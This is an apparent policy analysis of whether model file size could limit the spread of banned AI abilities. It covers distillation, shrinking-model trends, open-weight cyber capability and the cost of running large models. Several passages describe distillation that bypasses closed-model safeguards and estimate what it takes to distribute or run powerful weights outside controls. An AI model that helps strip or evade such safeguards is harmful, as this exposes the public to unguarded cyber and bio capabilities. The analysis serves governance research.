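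Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the students gained. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that a stronger model's text is very useful for starting a new model on reasoning, but that people oversell its effect and Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing distillation would cause only a temporary setback, which would hurt the small independent laboratories most. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think distillation plausibly has a significant influence and deserves attention because it is relatively fixable.

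### How close students come on longer tasks

The evidence from 2026 is less detailed than DeepSeek's table. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models' programming, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It gives no scores or sizes for the student models.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train the Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The 3.6 generation includes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the agentic coding model that fits in about 19 GB. Anthropic doesn't say which sizes Alibaba trained this way, but if this model was one of them, a distributor could already share some of Claude's skill in a file that takes about two hours to upload at 20 Mbit/s.

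Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a more direct comparison, if the US agencies are right that its predecessor learned from Claude. It did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the public test DeepSWE but much worse on tasks that Amazon kept private. Imitation may work best on the kinds of problem that the training text covers, or Moonshot may simply have prepared its model for well-known tests. If Moonshot did distil Claude, it used the method to improve one of the largest open-weight models, so distillation doesn't necessarily produce a small file.

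Removing half of Kimi K2's experts hurt its performance on longer tool-use tasks far more than its programming. Distillation does less damage than removing experts, because the student model trains at its final size, but the result suggests that a distilled model may also get worse at long tasks before short ones.

Premise 5 is therefore false for competition mathematics and short programming problems, where a 16 GB student model came close to its teacher in early 2025. It holds better for recalling obscure facts, where models of a given size have hardly improved. Nobody outside the companies has enough evidence to say whether it holds for long agentic work.

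### Access, computing power and a base model

A distributor needs access to the teacher model. Developers of closed models can ban accounts, demand identification and hide the model's full reasoning. Claude's customers now see only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training. Stronger safeguards can protect a particular skill. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking ability, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model.

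These defences don't cover conversations that customers have already had. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes the trade in other people's transcripts as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects the United States to lose this contest altogether.

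People can distil from an open-weight model without an account that its developer could ban. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because people can modify them. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a collection as large as DeepSeek's would cost about $65,000. If the distributor had to discard three answers for every one kept, the cost would rise to about $260,000. If K3's weights were later banned, people would still have the text they had already bought.

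Training the student takes little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at 6 × parameters × tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student and one pass through DeepSeek's examples, that is:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>

This amount of computation is less than a thousandth of the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 16 H100 chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored could finish the pass in about a day and a half if each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A treaty that caps only new training runs at that level would leave distillation legal and easy.

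The calculation omits the most expensive part, which is training the base model that becomes the student. DeepSeek started from Qwen and Llama models that Alibaba and Meta had already paid to train. The choice of base matters too, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat a Llama student twice its size on AIME. Good small base models are already public, so needing one would stop few people today. It would be a bigger obstacle for abilities that no public base model has in any form.

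### Dangerous skills and dangerous knowledge

Whether a student model would be dangerous depends on which capabilities make a model dangerous. Anthropic thinks general reasoning matters most, because it improves performance on nearly every task. In its research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the training text contained little about either subject. The safeguards that stop Claude from giving such help did not carry over to the student.

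Finding flaws in software seems the clearest case of a skill. The model can read the program it is attacking, and a computer can check whether an attack works. A trainer can therefore use DeepSeek's recipe of generating many attempts and keeping the successful ones. Zhipu did something similar when, by Anthropic's account, it turned public lists of vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and collected an American model's solutions.

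Biological weapons are the usual example on the other side. Someone who thinks rare knowledge is the bottleneck would point out that laboratory work depends on many obscure details that no program can quickly check, and that a small model is likely to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible errors. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter supports this view, since it implies that a 32-billion-parameter student could store at most 8 GB of knowledge, compared with 700 GB for K3.

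But an attacker needs only some of K3's knowledge. If a fact takes 20 tokens to state and must appear 100 times for the student to learn it, a training text as long as DeepSeek's could teach about 2 million facts. That is a tiny part of a frontier model's knowledge but might cover a specialised field well, provided the teacher can state the facts correctly and doesn't refuse to. The student could also look up facts in documents, although a user without expertise might not know which documents to trust.

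The evidence for the skill view is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic's result is evidence against treating biology as safe, but without scores it doesn't show whether the student was nearly as helpful as Claude or only somewhat better than before. A small file is more likely to carry a dangerous ability if people can practise that ability and check the results on a computer.

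## Shrinking models and growing frontiers

Premise 6 of the size argument is that the first five will stay true. That depends on two file sizes that have recently moved in opposite directions. The smallest file with a given level of ability has been shrinking as developers find better methods, such as distillation, while the file of the best available model has been growing.

### Measuring ability per parameter

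The best-known estimate of how quickly models shrink is the "densing law", which Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12/4, or 3.

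Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls as parameters and training text increase. Models that small do little better than guessing on real tests, so Xiao and colleagues used stronger existing models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score. They could then work backwards through both curves from any model's score to its effective parameters, assuming a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

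They applied this to 29 open-weight base models, meaning models that developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The scores came from five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date roughly followed this formula, with t in days:

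ln(highest density) = A × t + B

The fitted value of A was 0.0073, so density doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The headline figure of 3.3 months seems to come from rounding A to 0.007. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. Among later papers that cite it, *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.3 months, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives about 3.5. The difference hardly matters here, since it adds about a month to a prediction two years ahead.

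When density doubles, a model needs half as many parameters to get the same scores. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

### Objections to the densing law

The law describes test scores, and a small model can score well on a test without being equally good at other tasks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train on material resembling the tests, which inflates the scores, but they leave this problem for future work. They also have an interest in the result, because one of the two densest models they name is MiniCPM-3-4B. Tsinghua University, where many of them work, credits the team with the MiniCPM series.

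Li, who devised the obscure-facts test, accepts the law for reasoning and following instructions but not for factual knowledge, where models of a fixed size have not improved. A model that can narrow an institution's founding date to about 500 possible years must still store about 9 bits to identify the right one, and better training methods cannot remove that need.

Some of the past gains may also be hard to repeat. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training text. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Another tenfold increase would take 150 trillion, and developers may struggle to find that much good text.

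The law also doesn't mean that anyone can shrink an existing file at this rate. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones their developers had cut or distilled them from, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. A distributor who wants the full benefit of the trend has to wait for somebody to train a better small model.

Despite these objections, the history of GPT-4 shows that the rate is not absurd. The website LMArena rates models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. In data that Epoch AI collected, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,275, and a year later Google's Gemma 2 reached 1,286 with 27 billion parameters. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, as outsiders assume, the number of parameters needed for that rating fell by a factor of 67 in a year, or by half every two months. But short conversations are not a hard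 test, and GPT-4 may have been unusually wasteful with parameters. Developers have since learned to train smaller models on more text, so K3 probably has less waste to remove.

### How soon frontier scores reach a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long models running on a single gaming graphics card took to match the scores of the best models. The latest card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI counted only models whose weights fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits per parameter. The limit was 40 billion parameters, or about 22 GB, for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion, or about 15 GB, for an earlier card.

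| Measure | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (people's votes) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with this, although voters' preferences are also an imperfect measure of ability.

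These lags come from a period when the best closed models may have been fairly small. Erdil estimated their sizes at 200 to 400 billion parameters. At one halving every 3.3 months, shrinking models of that size to 40 billion parameters takes 8 to 11 months, close to the lag Epoch AI found. The size estimates are rough guesses, so the match may be partly luck. At the same rate, shrinking K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to 40 billion takes about 20 months. If the frontier has grown while the rate of shrinking has stayed the same, the lag on a gaming card should now be longer than in 2025.

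Ahmad Osman, who runs models on gaming cards, made a similar forecast in a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer. Osman expects a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, or late 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. According to AI Engineer's transcript, Osman also said that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters now beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, a year and a half later. That is a 15-fold reduction in parameters, or a halving about every four and a half months.

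### Open-weight models and cyber ability

Open-weight models have been catching up quickly in cyber ability, which is one of the likelier reasons for a ban. In an October 2026 *Data Insights* entry, Epoch AI found that they trail closed models by 6 to 7 months on an index of cyber tests. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, released in August.

Two government bodies reached similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that it performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found its cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*,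 the lag AISI measures has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a longer trend in which each generation of open models takes half as long to catch up as the one before.

These lags are measured against past closed models, so they may understate how long open models will take to reach the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models have just made a large jump, open models may take longer to close this gap than the last one.

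The comparisons show that a cyber ability found only in a guarded closed model may appear in a public download about half a year later, so nobody would have to smuggle the closed model's weights to get it. They include open-weight models of every size, so they don't show that the same ability fits in a small file.

GLM-5.3 also shows that a model's ability can grow without a larger file. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further training, which adds no parameters.

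Tan, Cui and colleagues argue that a larger model can be worse at security. In their theory, a large model is so good at guessing what an input was meant to be that it "repairs" signs of an attack before it can recognise them. They tested 12 models, and the scores rose with size up to a point and then fell. This is weak evidence, because the models came from different developers and differed in much more than size. It also concerns models' ability to recognise attacks, while a ban would be aimed more at their ability to carry them out.

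### From 1.56 TB to 24 GB

Suppose a government bans models with K3's ability, and the smallest file with that ability is K3's own 1.56 TB. How soon might the same ability fit in 24 GB? At K3's storage format, 24 GB holds about 45 billion parameters, slightly more than Epoch AI allowed for a gaming card. The time is:

halving time × log₂(old size ÷ new size)

Reducing 1,560 GB to 24 GB is a factor of 65, or almost exactly six halvings. The table shows the result for three halving times, counting from K3's release in July 2026. It also includes 100 GB, which takes about four halvings.

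| The file halves every | Time to reach 100 GB | Time to reach 24 GB | Date for 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 13 months | 20 months | March 2028 |
| 8 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | July 2030 |
| 12 months | 4 years | 6 years | July 2032 |

The fastest row assumes the densing law is correct. Estimates of training efficiency suggest slower rates. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the saving could come from either. If it comes equally from both, the number of parameters falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year and halves about every 9 months. With the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite, it halves every 15 months. If the whole saving came from fewer parameters, the halving times would be about 5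 and 8 months, respectively.

Developers may improve faster when they are catching up to a level others have already reached. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a factor of 60 per year, which would halve the parameters about every four months if the saving came equally from parameters and tokens. A commenter points out that training computation used to be a good measure of the resources an ability requires, but is less so for reasoning models, which use more computation when answering. A small model might therefore match K3 by reasoning for longer, which would keep its file small but require more computation for each answer.

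The dates also assume that test scores accurately reflect ability. If matching K3's ability took a model four times as large as matching its scores, then when a 24 GB model matched the scores, matching the ability would still take 96 GB. Shrinking that to 24 GB would take two more halvings, which would add 7 months, 16 months or 2 years to the dates in the three rows, respectively. The table doesn't apply to broad recall of rare facts.

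The date could be earlier, because part of the factor of 65 probably requires no new methods. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. A dense model could therefore probably match K3 with a much smaller file, though it would need more computation per word. Someone who cared mainly about file size would accept the extra computation.

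The dates also depend on 4-bit storage staying practical. Rounding parameters may do more harm to a model that fits more ability into each one. Somebody also has to pay for the training and publish the result. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to last for a considerable time because AI attracts so much investment, and think it might speed up if AI systems begin to do the research.

### The largest files are growing again

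The same progress that shrinks models also lets developers do more with large ones. Prices reflect both effects. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. But much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models.

Erdil traces the growth of the largest language models from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At that pace, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the leading closed models seem to have shrunk to a few hundred billion.

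Erdil attributed the dip largely to demand. After ChatGPT became popular, companies spent much more on running models for customers, so they trained smaller models on more text to make each answer cheaper. New research had also shown that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Developers could make that correction only once, which is one reason Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would grow by less than a factor of ten over the three years after that.

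Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, have grown in the way Erdil expected.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Approximate file size | Usual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 16 bits |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 0.67 TB | 8 bits |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 1.03 TB | 8 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 0.85 TB | mostly 4 bits |
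| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | mostly 4 bits |

In two years the number of parameters rose almost sevenfold, doubling about every nine months, but file size only doubled because developers stored each parameter in fewer bits. They have now used up most of that saving, so files should grow nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. This has already happened at Moonshot, where K3's file is 2.6 times as large as that of the 4-bit Kimi K2 Thinking from eight months earlier.

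If parameters kept doubling every nine months at this precision, the largest open-weight file would pass 6 TB in early 2028. By the densing law's estimate, a model with K3's present ability would fit in 24 GB at about the same time. The growth in file size is less certain than the table may suggest, because the table covers only five models from three developers. Another surge in demand, or a shortage of memory chips, could lead developers to make smaller models again.

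### Whether progress is speeding up

OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that the models had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

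The factor ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Techkoll also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that two indexes of finished models' capabilities show no matching change. METR researchers suggested that this mismatch might arise because models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason. Using them better can raise test scores with little change in the loss.

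gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the jump as a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case the rapid fall would be a one-off and the older trend could resume. The explanation fits the timing, but there are too few models since February to tell whether the faster rate will last.

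The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability with almost no change in the loss. Those gains are visible in finished models. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated around that time on three of four measures.

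nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the frontier as a whole has not sped up repeatedly. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same change in training methods.

The effect of an acceleration on file size depends more on its cause than on its speed. A lower loss can come from a larger model, more training text or better methods, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its models' sizes. If the fall since February comes mainly from larger models, the frontier's files are growing faster, but if it comes mainly from better methods, a given ability will fit in a small file sooner than the older trends imply. The loss curve alone doesn't show which is happening, so it is not a good reason to replace any of the halving times in the table. The gains from reinforcement learning are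 better evidence that the file needed for a given ability is shrinking, because that training needs no additional parameters.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A government could define a banned model by a fixed level of ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer network without help. The smallest file that meets such a definition keeps shrinking, so any protection from size eventually disappears. If the threshold were K3's ability, that might take from two years to more than six. In its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI drew the stronger conclusion from the gaming-card result that any frontier ability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That estimate may be too short for models as large as K3, but a law meant to last for decades can't rely on file size in either case.

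The threshold could instead move with the frontier, so that the ban covers every model at least as capable as the best model of a year or two earlier. The table shows the smallest file the ban would have to cover in each case if that earlier model's file was the size of K3's.

| The file halves every | Threshold one year behind | Threshold two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 125 GB | 10 GB |
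| 8 months | 550 GB | 195 GB |
| 12 months | 780 GB | 390 GB |

A threshold close to the frontier therefore preserves most of any protection that file size gives, unless models shrink as fast as the densing law implies. These figures will grow if the largest files keep growing, but the estimated dip in 2024 suggests that the best model is not always huge.

The right threshold depends on the purpose of the ban. A moving threshold suits a government that wants defenders to stay ahead of attackers. AISI describes the lag in cyber ability as time for people with access to the best closed models to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Once they have used that time to fix the flaws a model can find, the model is less dangerous, and the government could let the threshold rise above it. An ability that would help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even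 when better models exist. A ban on that ability needs a fixed threshold, which file size can help enforce only temporarily.

A government can also try to slow the shrinking itself. A ban on holding one model leaves everyone free to train a smaller one, but a limit on training might not. Training a dense model with 45 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama-3 used, takes:

6 × 45 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

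That is four times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty would bar anyone from training such a model from scratch with present methods. People could still distil new skills into the small base models that are already public. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves sixfold each year, and at that rate the same result would fit under the limit in about nine months. The treaty would therefore have to lower its limit over time, or slow the research that makes training more efficient, to keep such a model out of reach.

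## Running the model after the file has arrived

Someone who receives a weight file still has to run it. This suggests an alternative to the size argument, which is that file size does little to stop people from passing a model around but stops most of them from using it. Prices seem to support this. A $136 pocket drive can hold Kimi K3, while the four desktop computers that one enthusiast used to run it cost about $64,000.

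### Why the weights need fast memory

To produce a token, a processor has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory. It has no room to keep them all on the chip, so it fetches a new set for the next token. The arithmetic is quick by comparison. As Willison explains, the speed at which a model writes depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can fetch per second. The ceiling is:

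tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which take up 55 GB at 4.25 bits each. A computer that reads 800 GB a second from memory, about as fast as Apple's M3 Ultra chip, can produce at most about 14 tokens a second. A computer that reads the parameters from an SSD at 7 GB a second takes about 8 seconds per token. An answer of 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning K3 writes first, would take about six minutes from memory and 11 hours from the SSD.

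The published file runs slower than this, because the parts outside the experts take up 110 GB at 16 bits. With another 26 GB for the chosen experts, the maximum speed falls to about 6 tokens a second. To reach 14 tokens a second, someone has to quantise those other parts to about 4 bits as well.

K3 reads less than a tenth of its file for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so a fast system keeps all 1.56 TB in memory.

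### What the simple ceilings leave out

A slow drive matters less if the computer keeps the most-used parts of the model in memory. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face discussion page, the developers of the program WASTE describe running K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. WASTE shrinks the file to 1.05 TB by storing the experts at 3 bits. It keeps in memory the 27 GB used for every token and reads about 17 GB of experts from the laptop's SSD for each token. The laptop produces one token every three seconds, or one every 13 seconds if the file is on an external USB drive.

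Other hobbyists have used the same trick on smaller models. Willison (2026) reports that one ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and another ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding can raise the maximum speed. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all together, so the computer may get several tokens from one reading of the weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the widely used model-running project vLLM, reports that this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips.

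A server can also answer many people with one reading of the weights. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested K3 on a machine with eight B300 chips. One user got 101 tokens a second, while 64 users got 1,759 in total, or about 27 each. The total rose less than 64-fold, partly because different users need different experts. If 64 tokens each use 16 of a layer's 896 experts at random, the server has to read about 68% of them, compared with 2% for one token.

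The ceilings also leave out things that slow a model down. The model needs extra memory to keep track of a conversation, and computers that share the work have to exchange results. The model also has to process the user's prompt before it can write, and the speed of that step depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. The four desktop computers processed 238 prompt tokens a second, so a 100,000-token prompt of program code would take seven minutes.

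### Machines that ran Kimi K3 in 2026

Those four computers were Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes how Alex Ziskind connected them with cables and ran an 817 GB version of K3 at 14.7 tokens a second. Because each machine reads only its own share of the weights, the theoretical maximum for the four together is at least 59 tokens a second. Coordinating the machines probably accounts for much of the shortfall. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service using other models needed about 15 minutes.

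A single workstation can also run K3. According to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*, a user ran a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. Featherless, a company that hosts models, calculates that K3 can generate at most about 11 tokens a second when it runs from server memory. It considers such speeds fine for overnight jobs but too slow for agentic work.

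People can rent faster machines by the hour. The table's prices for the H100, B200 and B300 chips come from Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), which lists the rental company's prices on 12 November. The B200 speed comes from Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, and the B300 speed comes from Openzeka. All speeds are for one request at a time.

| Machine | Version of K3 | Price | Tokens per second | Time for 5,000 tokens |
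|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 64 GB of memory | 1.05 TB | not reported | 0.33 | 4.2 hours |
| Workstation, 768 GB of memory | 2-bit | not reported | 4 | 21 minutes |
| 32 H100 chips | full, 1.56 TB | $70 an hour | 5.8 | 14 minutes |
| Four Mac Studios | 817 GB | $64,000 | 14.7 | 6 minutes |
| Four B200 chips | 594 GB | $21 an hour | 36 | 2.3 minutes |
| Eight B300 chips | full, 1.56 TB | $54 an hour | 101 | 50 seconds |

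Rental prices vary widely. Spheron's prices are for machines it can take back without notice, and its H100 price once doubled in an afternoon. Hyperstack ran K3 on rented machines for $64 an hour, while DigitalOcean puts the cheapest suitable machine, which has eight AMD chips, at about $38 an hour.

The limit of 16 unmonitored H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not stop anyone from running K3 on Mac Studios. An M3 Ultra performs about 26 trillion operations a second and an H100 about 1,000 trillion, so Ziskind's four machines together have roughly a tenth of the computing power of one H100. They can run K3 because they have so much memory, so a treaty meant to prevent people from running large models would have to limit memory too. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on consumer computers as a possible measure, but in their rating such restrictions don't yet have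 even working prototypes.

### Models that fit on a gaming card

Much smaller models run well on a single inexpensive machine. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* reproduces an August 2026 list of speeds for the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer. Qwen3.6-27B produced 33 tokens a second, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B produced 81. The Spark costs about $4,000 and reads 273 GB a second from memory, according to Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark*.

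At 4.5 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B is about 15 GB, which fits easily in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. That card reads about 1.8 TB a second, which limits it to nearly 120 tokens a second with this model. The same calculation gives a limit of 18 for the Spark. The Spark's actual speed is higher, presumably because the set-up used speculative decoding.

Models between these sizes are also affordable to run. *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* (Morishige, August 2026) reported 76 tokens a second from the 284-billion-parameter model. The two Sparks would cost about $8,000 together.

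The models that are hard to run are therefore mostly the same ones that are hard to move. If a model with a dangerous ability fits in 24 GB, the file is easy to send and a gaming card can run it quickly. By Epoch AI's measurements, in 2025 it took 6 to 12 months for an ability that had appeared at the frontier to reach models of that size.

### Ord's argument about stolen weights

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives another reason why a copied file might be of limited use. Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power in training, or by using more each time it answers a question, for example by letting it reason for longer. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

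effective training = 10<sup>a + 0.7b</sup>

Here the developer multiplies the training computation by 10<sup>a</sup> and the computation per answer by 10<sup>b</sup>. If training stays the same and each answer uses 100 times as much computation (b = 2), the model performs as if it had about 25 times as much training.

Ord considers what would happen if training stayed at about the level of GPT-4 and all further progress came from computation at the time of use. A thief who stole the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that falls about fourfold each year. To get the best results, the thief would still have to pay for the computation behind every answer. At the scale at which people use leading models, that would cost much more than the training. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less attractive to users and less dangerous.

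The argument is weaker for someone who needs only a few answers. If a normal answer takes 5,000 tokens, one with 100 times the computation takes 500,000. Spheron ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s, handling 64 requests at once, for $6.65 per million output tokens. At that rate, the long answer costs about $3.30. A person with ten questions would pay about $33, while a company with a million questions a day would pay about $3.3 million daily.

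Ord acknowledges that someone could use an enormous amount of computation on a few important tasks. Using 100,000 times the normal amount would take 500 million tokens, which the same rented machine could produce in under three days for about $3,300. Ord points out that many methods stop improving long before that point, so the rule of thumb may not hold at that scale, but Ord expects developers to keep raising the limit. The cost of answers is a more serious obstacle to harmful uses that need a model to run constantly, such as attacking thousands of companies at once.

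Falling prices would also weaken the argument over time. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a rate that would cancel out a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer in two to three years. Some costs are already low. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost of running K3 for many programming agents at about $0.10 per million tokens. That figure covers both input and output tokens, so it isn't comparable with Spheron's.

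Machines with enough memory have not become cheaper in the same way. Apple stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio in March 2026, during a shortage of memory chips, and raised the price of upgrading to 256 GB from $1,600 to $2,000 (MacRumors, *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage*, 2026). In August, it announced a new 512 GB model for late October, which MacRumors expected to start well above $10,000 (*Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM*, 2026). A 256 GB version costs $11,219 at the University of Michigan Tech Shop (*Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*). Four of those would cost about $45,000 and might just hold the 817 GB version of K3.

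Renting avoids that expense. Eight B300s for three hours cost about $160, and a single user could get about 200 long answers in that time. Rental companies would be an obvious target for a ban, as MacCarthy argues, so renting would be less reliable for an outlawed model. Someone who could not rent could still use a slow machine. Even the laptop in the table could produce five or six long answers a day.

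Ord's scenario also depends on training making little further progress, but open-weight models have kept growing and OpenAI's pretraining loss has kept falling. Some developers also use heavy computation during training. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself with the help of a slow search through possible moves. Its developers trained it to choose the moves that the search recommended, so its weights contained much of the benefit of the search. Anyone who steals a language model trained in a similar way gets that benefit with the file.

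### One copy serving many people

Most people who want to use a model don't need the file. Anyone with a copy and a suitable machine can let others query it over the internet, as the developer of a closed model does. This doesn't technically require the developer's permission. Umans hosted Kimi K3 from its first day without any special arrangement with Moonshot, the model's developer, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*.

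Openzeka estimates how many people could share its machine with eight B300s:

users = simultaneous requests × (1 + pause between questions ÷ time per answer)

The machine could handle 32 requests at once without making people wait too long. Each answer took 3.65 seconds, so if each person paused for 45 seconds between questions, as Openzeka assumed, the machine could serve 427 users. But these answers were only 128 tokens long. At the same speed, a 5,000-token answer would take 142 seconds, and the machine could serve only about 42 users.

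Far more people could share the machine over a whole day. Running 32 requests at a time, it produces 1,126 tokens a second in total, enough for about 19,000 long answers a day. At 20 answers each, that would serve nearly 1,000 people, at a rental cost of about $1.30 per person per day. Long prompts would reduce the number of people. When Lambda ran 32 requests at a time on two machines with eight B200s each, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the machines produced only 298 tokens a second in total, which would be enough for about 250 people.

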